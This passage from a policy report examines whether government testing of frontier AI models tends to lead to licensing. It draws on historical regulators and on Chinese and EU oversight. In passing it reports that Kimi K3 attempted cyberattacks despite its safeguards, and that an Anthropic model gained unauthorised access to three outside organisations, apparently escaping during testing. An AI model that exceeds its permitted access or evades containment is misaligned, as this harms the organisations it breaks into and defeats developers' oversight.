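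Inspection did not prevent the deaths of 1847, the worst year, when about one in six of those who sailed to British North America to escape the Irish Famine died on the voyage or soon after landing. Harling (2024) writes in *Managing Mobility* that famine emigration implicated the British state in mass death. Parliament tightened the law several times in the next eight years, so it is hard to separate the officers' influence on those changes from the effect of the 1847 deaths.

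MacDonagh's critics thought his model made reform look too automatic. Parris (1960), in a reply also called *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, welcomed the attempt at a general model but gave much more weight to ideas, especially the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and his followers. Jenifer Hart argued in 1965 that historians like MacDonagh left out the people who campaigned for reform and those who blocked it. People in power can find an evil tolerable for a long time, and somebody has to persuade them that it isn't.

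The model also starts with officers who have a law to enforce. The Bureau of Mines accepted its limits while it did research, and its director asked for more power after years of checking mines against a code he could not enforce. AI testers have no such code, and a developer that ignores their warning breaks no law, so they don't build up a list of unpunished violations. This, along with the other motives that political scientists attribute to such agencies, might help explain why AISI has not behaved like MacDonagh's officers.

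### The Bureau of Corporations

In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt persuaded Congress to create a bureau to investigate large companies. It could compel them to produce witnesses and documents but could not forbid anything, and the president decided what it published. Roosevelt described its approach as "co-operation, not antagonism" in a message to Congress quoted by JD Supra.

Its first commissioner, James Garfield, proposed in his 1904 report that large companies should need a federal licence to trade between states. Roosevelt backed the idea, but Congress never adopted it.

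The bureau's work still had consequences. Its 1906 report on Standard Oil's secret railway rates helped the Justice Department bring the case that broke up the company in 1911. Its inquiry into meat-packers backfired when a federal judge ruled in 1906 that the government could not prosecute the packers' executives because they had given the bureau evidence under legal compulsion. Congress narrowed that immunity within months.

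The bureau's successor grew out of a court decision and the 1912 election, in which the trusts were a main issue. In the Standard Oil case, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law forbade only unreasonable restraints of trade. Many businesses wanted to know what counted as reasonable, and reformers feared that judges would excuse too much. The bill that passed the House in 1914 would have created little more than a stronger investigator. President Woodrow Wilson's advisers then persuaded him to support giving the new agency power to forbid unfair methods of competition. Conservatives objected that this power was too vague, and some reformers objected because they feared that a commission would end up protecting the trusts.

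Congress passed the Federal Trade Commission Act that September, and the commission (FTC) replaced the bureau in 1915. The FTC says it inherited the bureau's staff and unfinished investigations. Joseph Davies, the last commissioner of corporations, became the FTC's first chairman. His former deputy, Francis Walker, became its first chief economist and stayed for 26 years. The National Archives keeps the bureau's records from 1903 to 1914 in its *Records of the Federal Trade Commission*.

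The Bureau of Corporations' absorption into the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the clearest example of an investigator's staff and records passing to a stronger body, but it didn't guarantee the FTC a strong start. Winerman and Kovacic's *Outpost Years for a Start-Up Agency* describes high turnover among the early commissioners, large swings in staff numbers and a virtual suspension of antitrust during the First World War. The FTC also never became a licensing authority for business. It can order a company to stop a practice, but companies don't generally need its permission to begin one.

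### Still only advising

The National Transportation Safety Board opened in 1967 with crash investigators from an older aviation agency. The Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations. An early case gave Congress good reason to strengthen the board. In June 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner near Windsor, Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. The board recommended changes to the door. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have made them compulsory, but instead accepted the manufacturer's promise to deal with the problem. In March 1974, the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

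After the mine disasters at Centralia and West Frankfort, Congress eventually let the investigators close mines. An act that became law in January 1975 took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation but did not give it power to ground aircraft. The FAA already had that power and had failed to use it, so there was little reason to create a second regulator. The board did not want to be a regulator either, and has generally argued that it can criticise rules more freely if it doesn't write them.

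The board says that the organisations it advises adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure isn't fairly comparable with the 35% at coal mines in the 1940s, because the board may wait years before counting a recommendation as adopted or rejected. For example, after a train collision in 1969 it called for automatic systems that can stop a train when the driver makes a mistake. Congress didn't require them on many lines until 2008, a month after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

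### How much did the disasters explain?

| Body | Time until it or a successor could stop something | Did its officials ask for that power? | Were its findings public? | Did another regulator exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Mines | 42 years; 59 until fines for every violation | Its director did in 1969; in its early decades it left regulation to the states | Mostly confidential before 1940 | Yes, in the states |
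| Emigration officers | At most 22 years | Yes | Yes, through reports to Parliament | Customs officials, with little time for it |
| Bureau of Corporations | 11 years, through the FTC | Yes, but it asked for licensing | When the president agreed | No, though the Justice Department could sue |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Not in 59 years | No | Yes | Yes, including the FAA |

Four cases are too few to rank these influences, but they rule out some simple explanations. Publication did not turn the transportation board into a regulator. Officials who asked for power didn't always get the kind they wanted. An existing regulator could delay a stronger law, as state mining departments did by opposing federal inspection, or make it seem unnecessary to give investigators a veto, as the FAA did.

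Disasters seem to explain more, at least in mining.

| Disaster | Deaths | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Monongah, Darr and Cherry, 1907–1909 | 860 | Created a research bureau in 1910 |
| Major accidents of 1928 | 326 | Passed no mine safety law |
| Six disasters of 1940 | 277 | Gave inspectors a right of entry in 1941 |
| Centralia, 1947 | 111 | Passed an unenforceable code |
| West Frankfort, 1951 | 119 | Allowed some closure orders in 1952 |
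| Farmington, 1968 | 78 | Required frequent inspections and fines in 1969 |

The strongest law followed the smallest death toll in the table, though also the deadliest single event of its time. The difference was how far legislation had advanced before the disaster. In 1928 the union was weak and had no bill close to passing. By the end of 1940 its bill had passed the Senate, and when the Farmington mine exploded in 1968, President Johnson's proposal was two months old. Hechler doubts that any law would have passed in 1969 without the shock of Farmington, and he may be right, but Farmington alone would not have produced that law.

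This makes it difficult to say what the inspectors contributed. A disaster can lead a director to ask for more power and lead Congress to grant it, even if Congress pays no attention to the director. One check is to look at workers without such a bureau. In December 1970, a year after the coal act, Congress created federal safety enforcement for most other workplaces, few of which a federal safety inspector had ever visited. The politics of those two years probably explain a good part of both laws, although the coal act may have made the second easier to pass.

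The influence of the older research is easier to see in what the coal act required. Around 1930 the Public Health Service, which worked closely with the bureau, studied Pennsylvania miners and suggested a safe limit for coal dust. In 1969 the bureau calculated that this limit equalled about two milligrams per cubic metre of air, and Congress wrote that figure into the act. Without the earlier study, Congress might have set no limit or a poorly chosen one.

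The choice of cases is also a problem, because historians write about agencies that lasted long enough to leave archives or that became part of something important. Congress created an independent Air Safety Board in 1938 to investigate crashes, and President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it two years later. Few people cite it as an example of what happens to investigators without power. Nobody has a full list of such bodies, so the proportion that led to a regulator is unknown, but it is presumably lower than these four cases suggest.

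### What carries over to AI

O'Leary's compliance figures are probably the most useful part of this history for AI. Rich companies with a reputation to lose followed much of the advisory code, while small mines followed very little. The five or so frontier developers are more like the steel companies, so voluntary testing may look successful while they are the only ones at the frontier. The power to stop releases would matter more for a newcomer with less money and no working relationship with the testers.

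Centralia is also relevant to AI licensing. The White House halted CAISI's public reports with an instruction. If a licensing authority's superiors could block its refusals the same way, it would have the same problem as the Illinois inspectors. The narrower lesson of the meat-packers' case is that a law compelling developers to hand over evidence should specify whether officials can use it in a later licensing decision or prosecution.

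The miners' role has no obvious equivalent in AI. They faced the danger every day, belonged to a union that could stop the country's coal supply, and lived in districts whose representatives needed their votes. The people most at risk from a dangerous AI model may not know they are at risk, and they are unlikely to have a union.

Mine disasters also resembled one another. Coal dust exploded in 1940, 1947 and 1951, and each explosion added evidence for a remedy that the bureau had confirmed by 1922. AI may produce many small incidents that point to the same remedy, or its first disaster may be so large that the lessons learned would not make up for the harm. Closing a mine also removes the danger to the miners at once, but nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights. The emigration officer's certificate is a better comparison, because the officer had to act before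 the ship left.

The timing also differs. The first closure orders came 11 years after mine inspectors gained the right to enter, and mandatory fines came 17 years after that. In 2026, within months of the first executive order on testing, members of Congress wrote bills that included a power to block models, following an attack on Hugging Face that killed nobody. If one of those bills passes soon, Congress will have skipped most of the slow process that MacDonagh described, and the new regulator will start with fewer years of test results than were available for the dust limit in the 1969 coal act.

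The FRONTIER Act would put that regulator elsewhere in the Commerce Department, leaving CAISI in roughly the transportation board's position. The board has done useful work in that role for decades, but it has had legal protections that CAISI lacks.

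## China and the European Union: AI oversight that came with power to block or restrict

In both China and the EU, the officials who can demand information about an AI model can also restrict its use. China's internet regulator could already shut down online services when it began collecting forms about algorithms in 2022, and it later turned those filings into a check before release. The EU first put its powers over AI models into law, then had two years to find people who could use them.

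### How a Chinese filing became an approval

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices what people can see and say online. It had wide powers before it began regulating chatbots. In July 2021, for example, it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi. Since 2018 it had also required a security assessment from online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning roughly any service through which people could spread or pick up political views. Providers did the assessment themselves and sent a report to the local internet office and the police.

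The law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or products a user sees, came into force on 1 March 2022. Providers in the 2018 category had to describe their algorithms on a new online filing system and attach a self-assessment. They had to file within ten working days of launching the service, so at this stage the filing only informed the regulator.

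In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters text, images and sound) required more companies to go through the same system. The measures on generative AI followed that August. They created no new agency and required providers in the 2018 category to carry out a security assessment under the existing rules and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules.

In practice the CAC added a second filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and files its generative AI service with the provincial office before opening it to the public. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August.

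| Step | What the regulator reused | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rules, March 2022 | The 2018 category of services and the security assessment | An online filing system and a form about the algorithm |
| Deep synthesis rules, January 2023 | The filing system | Checks on users' identities, and labels on generated content |
| Generative AI measures, August 2023 | The category, the assessment and the filing system | A filing with the provincial office before public release |
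| Technical standard, early 2024 | Keyword lists of the kind that platforms used to censor posts | Minimum numbers of test questions, and pass rates |

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described this pattern in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He saw the algorithm registry as a tool that officials could reuse each time they wrote a new rule.

### What the officials test

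The test questions had to be new, because the 2022 system covered recommendation algorithms, which don't answer questions. A national standards committee described the new tests in a document called TC260-003. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), the authorities refer to such standards when they interpret and enforce the rules.

The standard requires a provider to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the government. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the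 first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything about Chinese history or politics.

Officials also ask their own questions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they had tested models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies, and that many of the questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked other companies what to change, and passed on the second attempt after several months.

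That experience explains why many analysts describe the process as approval. Chinese law distinguishes a filing, which puts something on record, from a permit. But a company that can't open its service until officials accept the filing is in much the same position as a permit applicant. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists the scheme under "Authorisation, registration and licensing", although it describes the instrument as a registration requirement. The scheme is licensing in practice for services open to the public. It does not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally.

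The number of approved services has grown quickly. The CAC's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Cui (2025), and those for 2025 come from China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The last figure adds the 120 services the CAC announced for the first four months of 2026.

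| Date | Generative AI services that had completed the filing |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| March 2025 | 346 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| April 2026 | 868 |

In 2025 the offices accepted more than eight filings a week. They could manage this partly because companies do much of the testing themselves. Applications that only call a model already on the list also go through a simpler registration, and 435 had done so by the end of 2025. The CAC publishes the services it accepts but not those it rejects, so outsiders can't calculate its rejection rate.

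The scheme has given Chinese officials a lot of practice in processing applications, but less with the dangers that most concern AISI and CAISI. A provincial office can be expert at spotting forbidden opinions and still have little idea whether a model could break into a power company's systems. Moonshot, for example, works under the Chinese rules, but the safeguards on its Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks.

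In China, a duty to provide information turned into a check before release within 18 months. The CAC could already order companies to take a service down, so its power didn't come from the filings, but the filing system gave it a convenient way to ask for more. A testing body without such power would still need a legislature to grant it, so China is weaker support for the forecast that testing leads to licensing than it might appear.

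The nearest American parallel is the Commerce Department, which already had export control powers when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the department began to expect a completed CAISI test before it would refrain from using those powers, developers could face something like the Chinese arrangement without Congress voting on it. Like the Hangzhou company, they would also have to guess what officials wanted.

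### Europe's timetable

European legislators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, before the European Commission set up the AI Office that would enforce the rules for the most capable models. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

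Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists four more duties that the Act places on developers of models that may pose "systemic risks". They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. These four duties apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The AI Office can also designate models below that threshold, which helps the Act stay relevant if the threshold becomes outdated.

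The Act lets a developer evaluate its own model and does not require a government laboratory to test every model. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that most large developers have signed, calls for outside evaluators, but a developer can do without one if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if the developer can't find a suitable expert. According to CSIS, industry thought even this went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

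Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how the Commission's powers escalate when it is not satisfied. The AI Office can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and the developer has to give them access, including to source code. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the law or reduce the risk. In the most extreme case, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

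A developer can avoid some of these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers can release a model in Europe without asking first, so this is not licensing. It is closer to the American bills that would let the government block a model it considers dangerous.

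### Building an office towards a known date

The Commission knew two years ahead when it would have these powers, and it was partly ready. It planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during the year in which developers had duties that nobody could enforce, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it did not appoint the panel's 60 experts until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

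The detailed rules on how to evaluate a model and conduct a case that might end in a fine entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that by then the AI Office had also appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

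The office had 145 staff in July, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. The research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, counted about 18 models above the systemic-risk threshold in May, so the safety team had roughly two people per model. AISI employed more technical experts, although it had no powers.

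The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, to use its new powers efficiently. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 positions should become available during 2027. The research group Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Unlike the US Bureau of Mines, the AI Office had hired most of its planned enforcement staff before it could enforce anything. Its powers give it a better argument for hiring the rest, because a budget committee can see what work will go undone without more staff.

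A deadline in the law does not guarantee even this much. EU countries were supposed to name their own AI authorities by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission whom to contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Those authorities enforce a different part of the Act, which covers AI systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit, but they had similar advance notice to the AI Office.

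Legislators can also delay rules, as they did with a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, but it gave the AI Office more to do, including supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

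### The powers before and after they began

The approaching date gave the Commission a little bargaining power before it could enforce the law. In the spring of 2026 it wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model but needed the company's consent. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported a Commission spokesman's reply that once the enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Anthropic later offered the agency access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It may have done so because of the deadline, or because it was offering early access to many network defenders anyway.

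The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe, calls supervision before that date very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one under threat of a fine.

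By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. CAISI or AISI, by contrast, would have had to accept what the companies chose to provide.

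The case also exposed a gap in the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the companies' testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU can recall a model that millions of people use but can't compel a developer to explain what happened when an unreleased one escaped. Mandatory testing would apply before release, so officials could learn more about unreleased models from a testing law with no veto than from a law with a power to recall.

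*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in late November the Commission was still questioning the two companies. There was no public sign that it had ordered an evaluation, fined a developer or restricted a model. Four months is a short time for a regulator. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content, but issued no fines in the first year. The team handling those cases was larger and had years of experience with competition cases.

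Besides a shortage of experts, fear of American retaliation may make the Commission cautious. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law in July, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Taking an American frontier model off the European market would presumably provoke a stronger reaction, even if the Commission had good evidence.

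### Does expertise have to come first?

European legislators agreed on the AI Office's powers before the office existed, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that a government must have expertise before a legislature can give it authority. The European case is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that officials need expertise to use their authority well, since the Commission has not yet used the powers that require the most technical judgement.

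The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) let the first chatbots open to the public in August 2023, about half a year before the committee published its standard for testing them. But the CAC had policed political speech for years, so it already had expertise in the danger it cared about most. That expertise would be of little help to a government that wanted to license models based on cyberattack or biological risk.

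The argument for building expertise first is stronger against immediate licensing than against a power to restrict models, like the EU's. A licensing authority has to answer every application, so if it opens without enough skilled staff, it will either delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones. An office that can restrict models can start with one worrying case. If it is inexperienced, it will miss some problems, but it won't hold up the whole industry.

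Congress could combine the two approaches by passing a testing law in which the power to block begins on a fixed date. The testing body could then plan its hiring, and developers could not keep delaying the power by arguing that the testers weren't ready, as they could under OpenAI's blueprint. The Commission had 24 months to prepare and was still short of staff, so the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay isn't obviously longer than officials need. However, the break-in at Hugging Face happened in the last weeks of Europe's wait.

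Under a testing law with no veto, developers who dislike licensing only have to stop Congress from passing another law. If the testing law also set a date for a veto to take effect, they would have to persuade Congress to remove or postpone it. That is usually harder, though companies that wanted more time to comply with Europe's high-risk rules got another 16 months.

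## How to tell whether testing is leading towards licensing

A testing law can prepare a government to run a licensing system while making legislators less interested in creating one. A simple model shows how the two effects trade off. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values.

### Demand and readiness

Legislatures rarely pass major laws on a new technology. They do it when an incident, an election or a change of leadership creates an opening. Let *d* be the chance that demand for licensing is strong enough during an opening. Let *r* be the chance that, given this demand, the government is ready, with workable tests, enough staff and a bill that can pass. The chance that licensing passes in that opening is

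*p* = *d* × *r*.

If there are *n* openings and each is independent of the others, the chance that licensing passes in at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose that without a testing law, *d* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.4. Then *p* is 0.12, and the chance over three openings is 1 − 0.88<sup>3</sup>, or about 32%. The other rows of the table assume that testing doubles readiness and reduces demand by a different amount in each row.

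| Assumption | *d* | *r* | One opening | Three openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing law | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12% | 32% |
| Testing halves demand | 0.15 | 0.8 | 12% | 32% |
| Testing cuts demand by a third | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16% | 41% |
| Testing cuts demand by two thirds | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8% | 22% |

Two people could therefore agree that testing doubles readiness and still disagree about whether it brings licensing closer. Testing can also raise readiness more when a government starts out badly prepared. If *r* is already 0.8, testing can raise it to 1 at most, so licensing becomes less likely once *d* falls below 0.24.

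The table leaves out timing. Legislators may feel relief on the day they pass a testing law, but officials need years to hire and train evaluators. If *d* drops to 0.2 at once and *r* stays at 0.4 until after the first opening, the chance over three openings is about 35% instead of 41%. Readiness can also fall again. If staff later leave and *r* falls to 0.5 while *d* remains 0.2, the chance in each opening is 10%, lower than with no testing law.

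Incidents, by contrast, make readiness matter more. If a disaster raised *d* to 0.6, the chance of licensing in a single opening would be 48% with *r* at 0.8, but only 24% with *r* at 0.4. When *d* is 0.1, the same difference in readiness adds just four percentage points. On this model, testing is therefore most valuable to people who expect a serious incident and want the government to have prepared for it.

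In practice, openings are not independent. A failed bill can discourage its supporters or leave them with a text to revive, as the miners' union had in 1941. Passing a testing law may also use up an opening. If *d* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.8, the two remaining openings give a 29% chance, compared with 32% for three openings and no testing law.

Demand and readiness can also affect each other. An alarming test result may help create demand, and strong demand may persuade Congress to pay for more testers.

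### When a weak law creates demand for a stronger one

In *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver describe three kinds of self-undermining feedback. Organised groups may suffer losses they did not expect when they accepted a policy. Politicians may win support by drawing voters' attention to how the policy hurts them. Or dissatisfaction may lead people to develop alternatives that nobody had seriously considered before.

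European support for biofuels is an example of the first kind. Farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups all backed the policy at first. Some turned against it when they learned more about how biofuels affect land use and food prices, and the European Union then reduced its support without ending it.

Dissatisfaction does not always lead to a stricter law. Developers that accepted testing because it seemed easy might find it slow or worry about leaks, and then lobby to weaken it. The outcome depends partly on which alternatives are ready. In 2017 congressional Republicans failed to repeal the 2010 health law, largely because they could not agree on a replacement that would not take coverage away from 20 million or more Americans. Jacobs and Weaver suggest that self-undermining feedback often explains why a reform happens, and self-reinforcing feedback explains the form it takes. In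 AI, Congress might act because a warning was ignored, and might then use the existing tests to decide what the new law should measure.

A testing body that reports a danger and has no power to act on it may create demand for licensing, but only if people can connect the harm to that lack of power. Pierson's work on policy feedback suggests that they must be able to trace a visible outcome to a government policy, and the policy to somebody they can blame. Whether they can do this depends largely on what the testers did before the AI system was released.

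| Before the release | What legislators may conclude if the model causes harm |
|---|---|
| Testers gave a public warning, and the developer ignored it | Officials need the power to stop a release |
| Testers gave the same warning in secret | Nothing about the missing power, unless somebody reveals the warning |
| Testers ran out of time | The testing body needs more staff, or developers should have to wait |
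| Testers finished and found nothing | The tests are poor, and the testing body may not deserve its budget |

Only a public warning leads directly to the case for a veto. Even then, Congress may be slow to act. A federal inspector had reported the coal dust at the Centralia mine months before the 1947 explosion, but Congress did not allow federal inspectors to order mines closed until 1952. A danger the testers missed could make licensing harder to pass, because a licensing authority would rely on much the same tests.

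The failure may also go unnoticed because the harm is gradual. If a model helps thousands of criminals write slightly better fraudulent messages, no single event prompts legislators to re-examine the test report.

A weak law can also divide the people who would otherwise campaign for a strong one. Andrea Campbell calls such laws "half solutions". Medicare and Medicaid, for example, gave health insurance to many elderly and poor Americans, the people whom private insurers found hardest to serve. This made it harder to build a movement for universal insurance. Similarly, an AI testing law that dealt with cyberattacks, which most worry banks and security agencies, could leave people concerned about other risks with fewer allies.

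### The summer and autumn of 2026

American politics in 2026 offers some evidence that an inadequate arrangement can create demand for a stronger one. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and a broad group of other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They acknowledged that AI companies had made progress on voluntary transparency but said it would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and require independent audits.

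The groups did not ask for official approval of every release. They based their case on failures that the summer's break-ins and whistleblowers had made public, and cited no finding by CAISI. Their letter is therefore better evidence against voluntary arrangements than evidence that testing leads to licensing.

Two weeks later the White House announced its agreement with six companies. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. A voluntary promise can be a useful first step, but it can also let a chance for reform pass. Capoccia explains in *When do institutions “bite”?* that those who control the timing of reform can delay it until the public has lost interest, and reformers then struggle to hold a coalition together.

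In this case the delay had not worked by early December, when members of Congress published stronger bills than before. If one of the companies misses the accord's 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors, or an auditor's warning has no effect, the groups that wrote in September will have a new reason to demand a law.

### Signs to watch

People who follow AI policy could look for signs that either forecast is coming true well before Congress votes on licensing. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) contains a similar checklist of risk factors and warning signs for judging whether a policy will last, and applies it to the 2010 health law. For AI testing, four signs seem most useful.

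| Sign | Towards licensing | Away from licensing |
|---|---|---|
| New bills | Legislators use the testing body's methods and add a power to refuse a release | Developers write the text, and it makes refusing a release harder |
| Testing staff | A new authority hires them or takes over their office | They join developers, or the new authority starts without them |
| Test findings | Developers change models because of them, but sometimes release one despite a serious warning | Nobody can name a release that a finding affected |
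| Lobbying after an incident | Supporters of testing ask for a power to stop releases | They ask only for more tests, or defend the existing rules |

The details of a testing bill are a better guide than its title to whether it leads towards licensing. The draft that Anthropic circulated in October would have required outside evaluations, but Hashim points out that evaluators could have certified themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public but, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, not the harm from leaving the model available.

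The department also could not have set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. If that draft had become law, a testing industry could have grown for years without the government getting any closer to having the power to refuse. After the criticism, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the part overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

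The three main December bills offer mixed evidence. All three include a power to block models, but only the SAFE AI Act gives new powers to CAISI by name. Hashim and colleagues report that this bill would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, long before most of the other measures took effect. For the first year and a half, the power to stop a model would therefore depend heavily on the testing skill the department already had.

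A simpler measure is where the testing body's evaluators go. A year after a new regulator opens, one could count how many have moved to the regulator, how many to auditors it supervises, and how many to developers. Checking the regulator's job titles would not be enough, because it could call people evaluators without hiring anyone who had tested a frontier model.

Test findings are the hardest sign to interpret. If developers fix every serious problem before release, demand for licensing may fall for a good reason. But developers would also have less to lose from a licensing law, since they would already be waiting for officials' advice. It therefore helps to record separately how many serious warnings testers gave, how many led to a change, and how many were ignored. If testers warned about six models in a year and developers fixed five, the debate about licensing would probably focus on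 the sixth.

Observers should decide what would count as a sign of movement towards licensing before they know the outcome. Otherwise they can describe any new rule as a step towards licensing or a substitute for it, depending on what they already expect. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, found a similar problem in research on drift, conversion and layering, three forms of gradual institutional change. The research lacked clear indicators for telling them apart, so they proposed some.

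Testing may also have little effect on later law either way. Galvin and Thurston warn in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that some policies never take hold. If no bill, hearing or campaign mentions the testing body for several years, both forecasts are probably wrong.

### Would the same thing have happened without testing?

Even clear signs of a move towards licensing cannot show what would have happened without a testing law. Governments often choose a weak law because opponents have already blocked a strong one, which makes it hard to isolate the law's effect by comparing countries that have testing laws with countries that don't.

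Imagine 20 countries. In ten of them, developers are powerful enough to prevent licensing for a decade, and the governments settle for testing laws. In the other ten, developers are weaker, and the governments hold out for licensing, which five of them get. Licensing exists in none of the countries with a testing law and in half of those without one. The testing laws had no effect in this example, but a researcher comparing the two groups might conclude that they prevent licensing.

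A testing law can also appear to cause a later licensing law when the same public alarm produced both. Similarly, a country with a powerful trucking lobby may create a fuel tax that pays only for highways, and later spend more on highways than its neighbour does. The tax may have caused the extra spending, or the lobby may have caused both.

Recording how close licensing was to becoming law before the testing law passed would partly fix this. If a licensing bill had already failed in committee, the continued absence of licensing afterwards is little evidence about the effect of testing. If the bill was a few votes short of passing and its sponsors dropped it once they had a testing law, the second forecast looks much stronger.

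Documents can also help show whether testing influenced a law. If a licensing law copied the testing body's threshold, or a legislator cited a particular finding when changing sides, that would be fairly direct evidence. By contrast, Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. If that bill passed, the White House's improvised restrictions might have influenced it more than CAISI's tests did.

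It is also useful to compare risks within one country. If Congress later required a licence for models that were good at hacking but not for those that could help with biological weapons, one plausible reason would be that the American benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Several prominent hacking incidents could also explain the difference, so a researcher would want to check whether the bill's drafters had used the benchmark.

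### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

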